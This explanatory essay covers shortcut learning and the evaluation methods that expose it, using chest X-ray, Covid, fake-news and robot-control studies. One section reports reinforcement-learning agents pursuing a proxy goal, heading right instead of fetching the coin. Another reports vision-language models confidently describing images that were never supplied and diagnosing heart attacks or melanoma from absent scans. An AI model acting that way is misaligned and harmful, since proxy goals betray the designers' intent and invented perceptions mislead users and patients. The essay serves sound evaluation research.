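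That last result distinguishes underspecification from a shortcut that improves accuracy on the data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they found suspicious. The marks reflected knowledge that was not otherwise in the photograph, so the most accurate model for those data had to use them, and choosing models by their test scores would favour it. With underspecification, some model that uses the intended features scores as well as the others, so the score gives no reason to choose it over them.

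The study probably understates the problem, as its authors say, because they mostly varied the random seed and left other arbitrary choices alone. For the same reason, finding that ten trained models behave alike does not show that they use the intended features. The networks trained on digits and vehicles behaved alike because they all ignored the vehicles.

### The coin at the end of the level

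The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent acts in an environment and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of action that lead to a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

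During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent did well on levels of this kind. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

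On the original levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right" lead to the same place, like two features that always coincide. An agent that follows the coin and an agent that just goes right would therefore get the same score on a test with any number of those levels. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin and rewarded it for doing so, but going right earned the same reward on those levels.

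Moving the coin shows that the agent does not rely on the coin, but not what it relies on instead. It might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall that the coin always stood beside. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. They also examined a second part of the agent, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses the actions. The critic gave its highest values near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

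The agent can learn to distinguish the coin from the end of the level even if they are in different places in only a few training levels. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A test set with the same 2% would have revealed much less, because an agent that missed every one of those coins would lose only 2 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), other researchers repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. They also found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in new levels.

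Variety did not work as quickly in every game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always in the top right corner. These agents went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Placing the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training helped only a little, and the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. In a third game, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, so it followed colour more than shape. It is not clear that this was wrong, because its training did not establish whether the goal was something yellow or a line.

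Even with the coin moved, a score can mislead without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and tested it on 50,000 with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, but a program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5% by running into it. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was looking for the coin. The 3.6-point difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

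Armstrong and colleagues, most of whom worked outside academia, report that their proprietary method, ACE, raised the figure to 71.7%. The method first collected images, without any reward, from 50 levels with the coin moved, and worked out two goals that fitted the original training. A person then chose between the goals by looking at two pictures, and the agent trained further on levels with the coin moved. The original levels could not have produced this improvement, because it required new levels where the two goals called for different actions and a person to decide which goal was intended.

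## Does test data from a different source reveal wrong reasons?

Test data from a different source can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, but only if the shortcut's relationship to the label is different in that data. Model A follows the cloudy patch, and Model B follows the mark from the portable machine. Suppose the patch agrees with the label on 90% of films at every hospital, but the mark's rate of agreement varies between hospitals. A program that uses both features, and chooses between them with equal probability when they conflict, has an accuracy halfway between those of the two models.

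| Films on which the mark agrees with the label | Model A (patch) | Model B (mark) | Program using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The program that uses both features shows how hard an external score is to interpret. If the patch agrees with the label on a share *p* of films and the mark on a share *t*, its accuracy is

(*p* + *t*) / 2.

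A fall to 80% could mean that the mark has become less reliable (*p* = 90%, *t* = 70%). It could equally mean that pneumonia is harder to see at the second hospital and the mark works as before (*p* = 70%, *t* = 90%). The result could also stay at 90% while the shortcut misleads the program more often (*p* = 98%, *t* = 82%), for example because the second hospital's patients have more advanced disease and the easier cases make up for the extra errors.

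Researchers have produced the pattern in the table with handwritten digits whose colour is linked to the label. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods were accurate on two sets of digits where the link ran in one direction and inaccurate on a third where it was reversed. Adding a fourth set with the usual link left a large gap in accuracy between the worst set and the typical one, while adding a set with the reversed link instead mostly closed the gap.

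### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is an early comparison of internal and external tests in radiology. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's network. Zech and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai, and from both.

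| Training films | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 at Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 at Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 at Indiana |

The external score was clearly lower in three of the five comparisons. The other two are only weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH model at Indiana runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the true drop could be large or zero.

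The model's AUROC was 0.931 on the combined test set, higher than on the Mount Sinai films alone (0.805) or the NIH films alone (0.733). This can happen because about 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH films. The AUROC compares each film that shows pneumonia with each film that doesn't, and in roughly 73% of those pairs in the combined set, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from NIH. A program could get all of those pairs right by ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without examining the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule alone has an AUROC of 0.861.

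Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the two hospital systems apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the films from each, helped by the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates had raised the score, they assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the systems.

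| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Internal AUROC | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but the score at Indiana did not improve. The rise in the internal scores is not noise, though the differences within the last column may partly be, because Indiana had so few cases.

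The same problem can occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The researchers learned only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that one department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed.

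The size of the drop is also a poor guide to which model to choose. The model trained on both hospitals had an inflated internal score, and its score dropped the most in Indiana. It still scored the highest of the three there, although the intervals overlap.

### Shortcuts that carry over to the new hospital

Early in the Covid pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had learned from datasets in which every positive X-ray came from one source and every negative X-ray from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such models and tested them on two datasets.

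The first dataset imitated those in the published work. Its positive films came from a collection of 408 images that other researchers had taken from scientific publications and websites, and its negative films were the NIH ones that Zech and colleagues had used. The second was meant to be closer to ideal, since all its films came from the Valencia region of Spain. The negatives came from a collection of 96,270 films from one hospital, and the positives from 1,596 films taken at several hospitals in a different period.

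Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-out films from it but lost about half of their predictive performance on the Valencia films. (Performance is measured from chance, an AUROC of 0.5, so a fall from 1 to 0.75 is a loss of half.) Models trained on the Valencia films also did well on held-out films from their own dataset and badly on the other. This surprised the researchers, who had expected films from a single region to contain fewer shortcuts.

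DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations of the drop. Complex networks might be especially prone to learning irrelevant details, but the drop was no smaller for a simpler network or a logistic regression. Training the model on Covid alone, instead of on Covid and 14 other findings, did not reduce it either. The label might also mean different things in the two datasets. A published X-ray probably shows visible signs of Covid, whereas a Valencia patient could have a positive laboratory test and clear lungs. The researchers therefore counted Valencia X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, but the drop remained.

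These checks do not rule out other explanations, such as that real signs of disease may look different on a picture cropped from a journal. The case for shortcuts is much stronger because the researchers also edited films and found that swapping the left-right markers of a positive and a negative film changed the model's output far more than swapping random patches did.

The half of the performance that survived external testing may have depended partly on features other than signs of Covid. They found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the projection (the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body), could still do so on films from the other dataset. The patient's position in the picture also differed between positive and negative films in a similar way in both datasets, and moving the shoulders to the top of a film raised the model's estimate of Covid. If men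 made up a larger share of the positive cases in both datasets, recognising men could raise a model's score on both the original and external test data.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of disease. This follows if shortcuts account for all of the half of performance lost on external data and at least some of the rest. That reading is reasonable, but the researchers showed only that a network can detect sex and projection on new films. They did not show that the Covid models used either one, or measure how much each contributed to the external score.

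Some shortcuts may be present in nearly every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a tube, and a model may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the collapse. Such a model could pass external tests at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet. Zech and colleagues say that such models "may even generalize well" but be of little clinical use.

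Language has regularities of the same sort. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) studies programs that answer questions about a text. One known shortcut is to pick a phrase close to words from the question. Another is to pick the first person mentioned if the question begins with "who". Both depend on how people write texts and questions, so they may well work on a new collection too.

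Collecting the training data differently can prevent some shortcuts. DeGrave and Janizek advise that each hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared a model trained on such data, from the Henry Ford hospitals in the United States, with one trained on COVIDx, a public dataset of similar size.

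| Training data | Internal AUROC | Wisconsin | Valencia region | Multi-hospital US dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score was close to useless elsewhere. To see which image features it could have relied on, Zhang and colleagues randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups, changed the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained networks to tell the groups apart. Although these networks were trained without any examples of Covid, they separated the positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx with an AUROC of 0.81 for contrast and 0.84 for sharpness. On the three external datasets, their AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.56.

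Zhang and colleagues also cite the Henry Ford model's steady scores as support for their expectation that its training data contain no such shortcut. But the scores could also be steady because the model relied on something that all four datasets share. For instance, if Covid patients who had X-rays were older than other patients in all four datasets, the model could have learned to recognise age.

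### A drop without a shortcut

A model that uses only the intended features can also score lower at a new site. In Zech and colleagues' data, most of the Mount Sinai films were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films were of outpatients. Mount Sinai films were also labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. Either difference would change the score of a model that used only the lungs. Scores can also rise, because a model trained and tested on carelessly labelled films may do better on an outside set of clear examples picked by a physician.

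A model's performance can drop even on data from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a Covid model had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, with data collected over a partly overlapping period.

Testers can narrow down the cause by changing one thing about the external set, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they tightened the Valencia labels. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* altered a test set from Leeds so that other kinds of pneumonia also counted as positive. A model that detects pneumonia in general, rather than Covid specifically, should do better on the altered version.

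Another useful check is to train a second model on the new source and see how well it does there. If it also scores badly, the new cases are probably just harder. The drop then divides into two parts:

drop = (first model at home − second model at home) + (second model at home − first model away).

The first bracket reflects how difficult the new source is, and the second reflects how much performance the first model loses because it was trained on data from a different source. This division is only rough, because the second model may be using shortcuts of its own.

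*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026), a preprint on fake news and sarcasm, contains the figures for such a comparison. Haroon trained the same language model, XLM-RoBERTa, on one collection of texts at a time and tested it on another for the same task.

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy at home | Accuracy away | Accuracy of a model trained on the second collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm: debate posts → tweets | 78.7% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
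| Urdu news: Ax-to-Grind → Notri-Fact | 92.9% | 50.1% | 95.3% |
| Urdu news: Notri-Fact → Ax-to-Grind | 95.3% | 77.3% | 92.9% |
| English news: ISOT → WELFake | 100% | 50.1% | 98.8% |

The sarcasm model lost 14.7 points on the tweets, but the change of source accounts for at most 4.5 of those points. A model trained on tweets was right on only 68.5% of them, so about 10 points come from the tweets being harder or from there being too few of them to learn from (fewer than 4,000). Part of the remaining 4.5 may come from a difference in labels, since the tweets were labelled for irony and the debate posts for sarcasm.

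The Urdu result is different. A model trained on Notri-Fact was right 95.3% of the time on that dataset, so its articles are not hard to classify. Yet the model trained on Ax-to-Grind did no better than chance on them, labeling 99.7% as fake. Haroon attributes this to length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, while in Notri-Fact both kinds average around 160 to 170, so a model that judged by length would label every Notri-Fact article fake.

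One of Haroon's results complicates that explanation, though it fits the pattern well. When the study cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words for both training and testing, accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%, so the model didn't need most of the difference in length to reach its internal score. It may still have used length when it was available, as networks often do with easy features. Haroon doesn't report how the model trained on shortened articles performed on Notri-Fact, which would have been more informative.

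For the English collections, Haroon suspects that the model learned to recognise a publisher. All the real articles in ISOT come from the news agency Reuters, and all the fake ones come from a list of suspect websites. Even simple word-counting methods classified held-out ISOT articles perfectly, which gives reason to doubt that the test measures the ability to detect false news.

### When internal and external accuracy rise together

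Comparisons of many models seem more encouraging. The models in Recht and colleagues' study kept almost the same order on the new ImageNet photographs as on the old ones. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found the same tendency on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and wildlife photographs, where models with higher internal accuracy also had higher external accuracy. The correlation was strong across model types, training set sizes and lengths of training, but weaker for some artificially altered photographs and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images.

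The points on the graph can lie along a rising line even when every model relies on a harmful shortcut, because the line describes only the differences between models. If all of them rely on the same shortcut to the same extent, they may all lose 20 points of accuracy at a new site and still form a perfect line. People have often taken this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare, because a model that gained internal accuracy from a shortcut that fails elsewhere should lose external accuracy and fall off the line. This reasoning assumes that the models differ in how much they rely on the shortcut.

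The average over an external test set can also hide a group of cases on which better models do worse. Suppose the mark is misleading on 200 of 1,000 external films, and a newer program relies on it more than an older one.

| | Older program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 80% | 90% |
| 800 external films on which the mark does not mislead | 75% | 87% |
| 200 external films on which the mark misleads | 60% | 40% |
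| All 1,000 external films | 72% | 77.6% |

Programs with higher internal accuracy are also more accurate on the external set as a whole, as Miller and colleagues would expect. But the newer program is much worse for the patients in the third row.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this often happens in practice. Their method, OODSelect, searches an external test set for subsets of cases where the usual correlation breaks down, and it found them in widely used benchmarks. A search through thousands of cases will always turn up some on which good models happen to fail, so a subset is weak evidence unless the pattern also holds for models not used in the search. The cases in these subsets resembled one another in content, which suggests that the selection was not purely accidental.

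*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (ICLR 2026) argues that the benchmarks are at fault. Many were built to test whether models cope when shortcuts stop working, yet ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, often gives the highest external accuracy on them. The paper attributes this to external data that do not contain the harmful changes. In our example, this would be like testing at a second hospital where the mark still agrees with the label on about 90% of films. The two accounts are compatible, since a benchmark may contain harmful changes in a small part of its data and none in the rest. On either account, a rising line is poor evidence that models are free of shortcuts.

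### What many different sites can add

Each additional site gives a shortcut another chance to fail. If the mark's link to pneumonia is broken at a share *c* of hospitals, and the developers pick *k* of them at random, the probability that at least one exposes the shortcut is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ.

If the chance *c* that one external hospital exposes the shortcut is 20%, the chance that at least one of ten does is 89%. Testing ten times as many films from a single hospital would leave the chance at 20%. The developers also have to report each hospital's results separately, because an average over ten may hide one where the program fails. If a shortcut works at every hospital, as the chest tube might, *c* is zero and testing at more hospitals won't expose it.

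Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that tests can in principle be so varied that a model would have to understand what causes what to pass them all. They represent a task as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. In our hospital, for example, pneumonia causes the cloudy patch, and being very ill leads staff to use the portable machine, which prints the mark. A test condition changes one or more variables by a rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as fixing a variable at one value or reversing it. They call this a local intervention. They also allow mixtures, in which each change happens with a set probability.

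The model receives a description of the change and has to decide. Its regret is how far its average result falls short of the best achievable with the same information. If the regret is zero under all mixtures of local interventions, the model's decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal network behind the result, including all its probabilities. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good causal model is sufficient for low regret.

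The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. Suppose a program has to guess a patient's diagnosis without a film, and a share *p* of the patients has pneumonia. A change to the ward then cures each patient with probability *q*. The program should answer "pneumonia" as long as

(1 − *q*) × *p* > 0.5.

If a perfect program switches to "no pneumonia" when *q* reaches 37.5%, *p* must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. We can work out the other probabilities from other mixtures, as well as the direction of the arrows, because curing pneumonia makes cloudy patches rarer, but painting cloudy patches on films doesn't cause pneumonia.

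The theorem requires that the decision not affect the outcome on which it is judged. This is true of classifying a film but not of choosing a treatment, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this condition. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise one fixed answer would pass every test, and the network must include all common causes of its variables. Even then, the result fails for rare, finely balanced tasks.

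The most important condition for external testing is that the model must do well under interventions on every variable in the network, including unobserved ones. Testing at a few other hospitals covers far fewer changes than that. Richens and Everitt expect that a model robust to fewer changes must still have some causal knowledge, but they do not calculate how much good performance at a given set of sites would guarantee. They also note that selection bias does not fit naturally into their framework, which matters here because much of the difference between hospitals comes from which patients they admit.

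Even a model that met all the conditions would still use shortcuts in the sense used here. Because the mark adds information beyond what the patch reveals, a model given the hospital's identity would rely on the mark at our hospital and ignore it at a hospital that uses the portable machine for everybody.

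## What is learned by removing or changing parts of the input?

Removing part of the input shows whether a model can pass a test without it, and changing a single feature shows whether a particular model relies on that feature. Neither method requires data from a second hospital, but someone has to choose which part of the input to remove or change.

### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a model that gets only part of the input, so its score shows how well that part alone predicts the label. An early use was in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The second sentence alone should not reveal the label, but Verma (2026) recounts in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* that models given only that sentence did much better than chance, because people had worded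 these sentences in ways that correlated with the label. For example, if writers who are asked for a contradiction often just add "not", that word predicts the label.

Verma applied the idea to ISOT, the collection of news articles on which Haroon found that even word-counting methods scored perfectly. Each article has a subject label, such as "worldnews". A classifier given only this label reached an F1 score of 1.000, the maximum, because no label occurs with both real and fake articles. This is a serious problem for anyone who left the label in the data, but it is not evidence about classifiers that never had it.

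A simple classifier that read the articles without the subject label scored 0.9935. Verma then removed the name of the Reuters news agency, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles, and the duplicates, which had caused 19.4% of the test articles to appear in the training data too. The score fell only to 0.9814. It was still 0.926 after the 1,000 most influential words were also removed, and headlines alone gave 0.927. The remaining clues were house style, such as "said" and weekday names in agency reports, or "featured image" on websites. Deleting individual words does not remove a shortcut that is spread over the whole text.

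Verma also trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The F1 score of the best simple classifier fell from 0.99 to 0.81, but much of that drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the new test set (12% instead of 46%). With the original share restored, the score was 0.94. With the same adjustment, DistilBERT, a language model that had done better than the simple classifiers on the ordinary test, fell from 0.999 to 0.69. On LIAR, a separate collection of political statements, every classifier had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. The LIAR statements average 18 words, against 415 for the ISOT articles, which may partly explain the low scores.

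### Visual tests without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks meant to test visual understanding, three of them medical. They ran the models with and without the images or video frames, using the same prompts and not mentioning that anything was missing. Without the visual input, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. The figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

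These percentages are ratios of raw accuracies, so random guessing accounts for part of them. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% with the images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. A fairer measure subtracts the chance score from both figures:

(accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance).

On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy when the images were removed. If every question has five options, guessing would score 20% on average. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share to 57%, which is still high for a test of reading microscope images.

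Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Their counts contain two exceptions, both for Gemini-3-Pro. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, for instance, the model answered 37.9% of the questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

They then trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's private test set, it outscored all the frontier models and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original language model was released about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. But the training gave it 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's makers word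 questions and choose wrong options, practice that a radiologist answering from the X-ray doesn't have. The result therefore shows how much the text of the questions and options reveals about the answers, but provides little evidence of how well radiologists or the other models read X-rays.

The result of a partial-input test can also depend on what the model is told. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they removed the image without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in 5. They suggest that a model that assumes there is an image picks up hidden patterns that it does not use when told to guess. As they acknowledge, this is an inference from the scores. The instruction to guess may simply have led to less careful answers.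 Either way, developers who screen questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that a model can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro had already been filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still got 47.9% right without images.

On 200 further questions about absent images, the models tested described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. This matters in ordinary use because an upload may fail. Gemini-3-Pro was also asked for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, in prompts that stated one image was attached when none was. It diagnosed diseases far more often than it reported a healthy patient, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

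Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the models' ranking in two of them. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower figure does not measure the share of such images it can read, because the procedure also discards sound questions that a model answered correctly by luck. With five options and three models guessing independently, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The procedure also keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random answers. Asadi and colleagues say the new scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

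### What a strong baseline proves

A strong baseline shows that a model can pass the test without the intended input, but not that any other model does so. Suppose a text-only baseline is right on 90% of the cases and a model that also gets the X-ray is right on 97%. Even if the full model is right wherever the baseline is, that accounts for only 90 of its 97 points. It must therefore be right on at least 7% of all cases where the baseline fails. In general, this share is at least

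accuracy of the full model − accuracy of the baseline.

Since the baseline fails on 10% of the cases, the full model gets at least 70% of those right. The full model must be using information the baseline lacks, or making better use of the text. That information could come from the lung or from the mark from the portable machine, which a text-only baseline cannot detect either.

If both models scored 90%, the formula would give a minimum of zero, but the full model might still be right on every case the baseline gets wrong, and wrong on an equal number that the baseline gets right. Developers can check this by comparing the two models' outputs case by case.

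A weak baseline doesn't prove that the text is free of shortcuts either. One model, trained and prompted in one way, found little in the text, but another might find more. A weak baseline also doesn't rule out shortcuts in the image. In our hospital example the mark is on the film, so a more useful baseline would be a program given the films with the lungs covered. If it still scored 90%, the developers would know that the rest of the film predicts the diagnosis.

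A model may even use the intended ability when it answers from partial input. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that choose the right answer to a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. Given the options "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", a model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer the question it inferred. *BenchMarker* treats only the first route as a serious flaw in the test.

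To tell the two apart, they ask language models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. Another language model judges whether the guessed question matches the real one. If it does not match but the answer is right, the question counts as having a shortcut. The best of these judges agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 items, while a judge that never found a shortcut would have agreed on 64%. The method also assumes that the guessed question shows how the model reached its answer, but the model might have chosen the odd one out and then made up a question to fit.

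### Results for separate groups of cases

A stratified test gives separate results for groups of cases, such as those where a suspected shortcut agrees with the label and those where it doesn't. Here are the expected results on 1,000 films from the earlier example, where the cloudy patch and the mark each agree with the label 90% of the time.

| Program | 900 films where the mark agrees with the label | 100 films where it does not | All 1,000 films |
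|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the patch | 810 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) | 90% |
| Uses only the mark | 900 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 90% |
| Uses both, choosing at random when they conflict | 855 right (95%) | 45 right (45%) | 90% |

All three programs have the same overall accuracy, but their accuracy on the second group differs. With 100 films in that group, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points for the first program and 10 for the third, so the difference is clear. If the mark always agreed with the label, the group would be empty.

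Researchers often group cases by whether the cue is present, but accuracy within a group can again fail to show that a program relies on the cue. Half of the 1,000 films show pneumonia, so 500 carry the mark, and 450 of those show pneumonia. The program that uses only the mark outputs "pneumonia" for all 500 and is right on 90% of them. The program that uses only the patch is also right on 90%. Within this group, the AUROC is 0.90 for the program that uses the patch but 0.5 for the one that uses the mark, because a mark on every film cannot help to rank one above another.

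*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) applied stratified tests to models that predict cancer biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. A biomarker is a measurable property of a tumour, such as a mutation in the BRAF gene, which hospitals normally detect with a molecular test. BRAF mutations often occur with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. A model can therefore predict the mutation fairly well by recognising signs of MSI.

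Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*, a republished University of Warwick press release, describes a study of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. The models' accuracy fell substantially when the researchers looked only at MSI-positive tumours or only at high-grade breast cancers. They also compared the models with a partial-input baseline that used only tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For certain biomarkers, the baseline reached about 75% and the models just over 80%, so a hospital that has the grade would gain little from such a model.

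A model that relies on MSI should score lower within a group of tumours that share the same MSI status, but a lower score could have other causes. Those tumours may look more alike, which could make BRAF mutations harder to recognise even for a model that doesn't rely on MSI. Similarly, pneumonia patients at our hospital who were well enough to avoid the portable machine may have had milder disease, so a program that uses only the patch could also do worse on their films.

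Whatever the cause, a doctor who already knows that a tumour is MSI-positive needs to know how accurate the model is for such tumours, which the overall score does not measure.

### Changing one feature and running the model again

By editing the input, testers can check directly whether a model relies on a feature. In our hospital, they could erase the mark from the films that have it, add it to the others, and run the program on both versions of each film. The measure is

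share of outputs that change = films with a different output / all films.

The share of outputs that change is 0% for the program that uses only the patch, 100% for the one that uses only the mark, and about 50% for the one that uses both. The test requires no labels. It also works if the patch and the mark coincide on all of the hospital's films, in which case a stratified test is impossible because there is no second group. Testers should also record how much the program's score changes, since a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the output unchanged at a threshold of 0.5.

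A program that always outputs "no pneumonia" would pass a test that only checks whether the output stays the same when irrelevant features change. Testers therefore also need to change the intended feature and check that the output changes with it. Contrast sets, which Verma lists among the standard tools for finding shortcuts, do this for text. People who know the task make small edits that change the right answer, such as turning "worth seeing" into "hardly worth seeing" in a film review. This is much harder for X-rays, because someone has to produce a convincing image of the same chest with and without pneumonia.

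If editing is impractical, testers can select real cases in which the cue and the label are paired differently. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stable but Wrong* with chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They created a shortcut through selection alone, using real films with genuine disease labels. In the training films, every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. The trained model was 97.9% accurate on validation films with the same pairing, but only about 40% accurate on films with the pairing reversed.

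The drop does not show that the model relied only on the direction. If it had, and the exchange was complete, its accuracy should have been close to 0%. The direction also affects the intended feature, because the heart looks larger on a film taken from front to back. Even a model that only measured the heart would make more mistakes after the exchange, so part of the drop may not come from a shortcut.

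### Crossing an instruction with a visual cue

Testers can identify a shortcut more easily if they record which mistake a model makes as well as how often it is wrong. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, did this with models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Each experiment had two tasks, A and B, and two visual cues that should not matter, such as the camera angle. During training, task A always came with the first cue and task B with the second. The researchers then swapped the cues, giving instruction A with the second cue and instruction B with the first.

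They report the success rate and a shortcut rate, which is the share of crossed trials where the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the instruction. The table gives results for four models in simulation, where the cue was a large difference in camera angle.

| Model | Success, usual pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
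| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |

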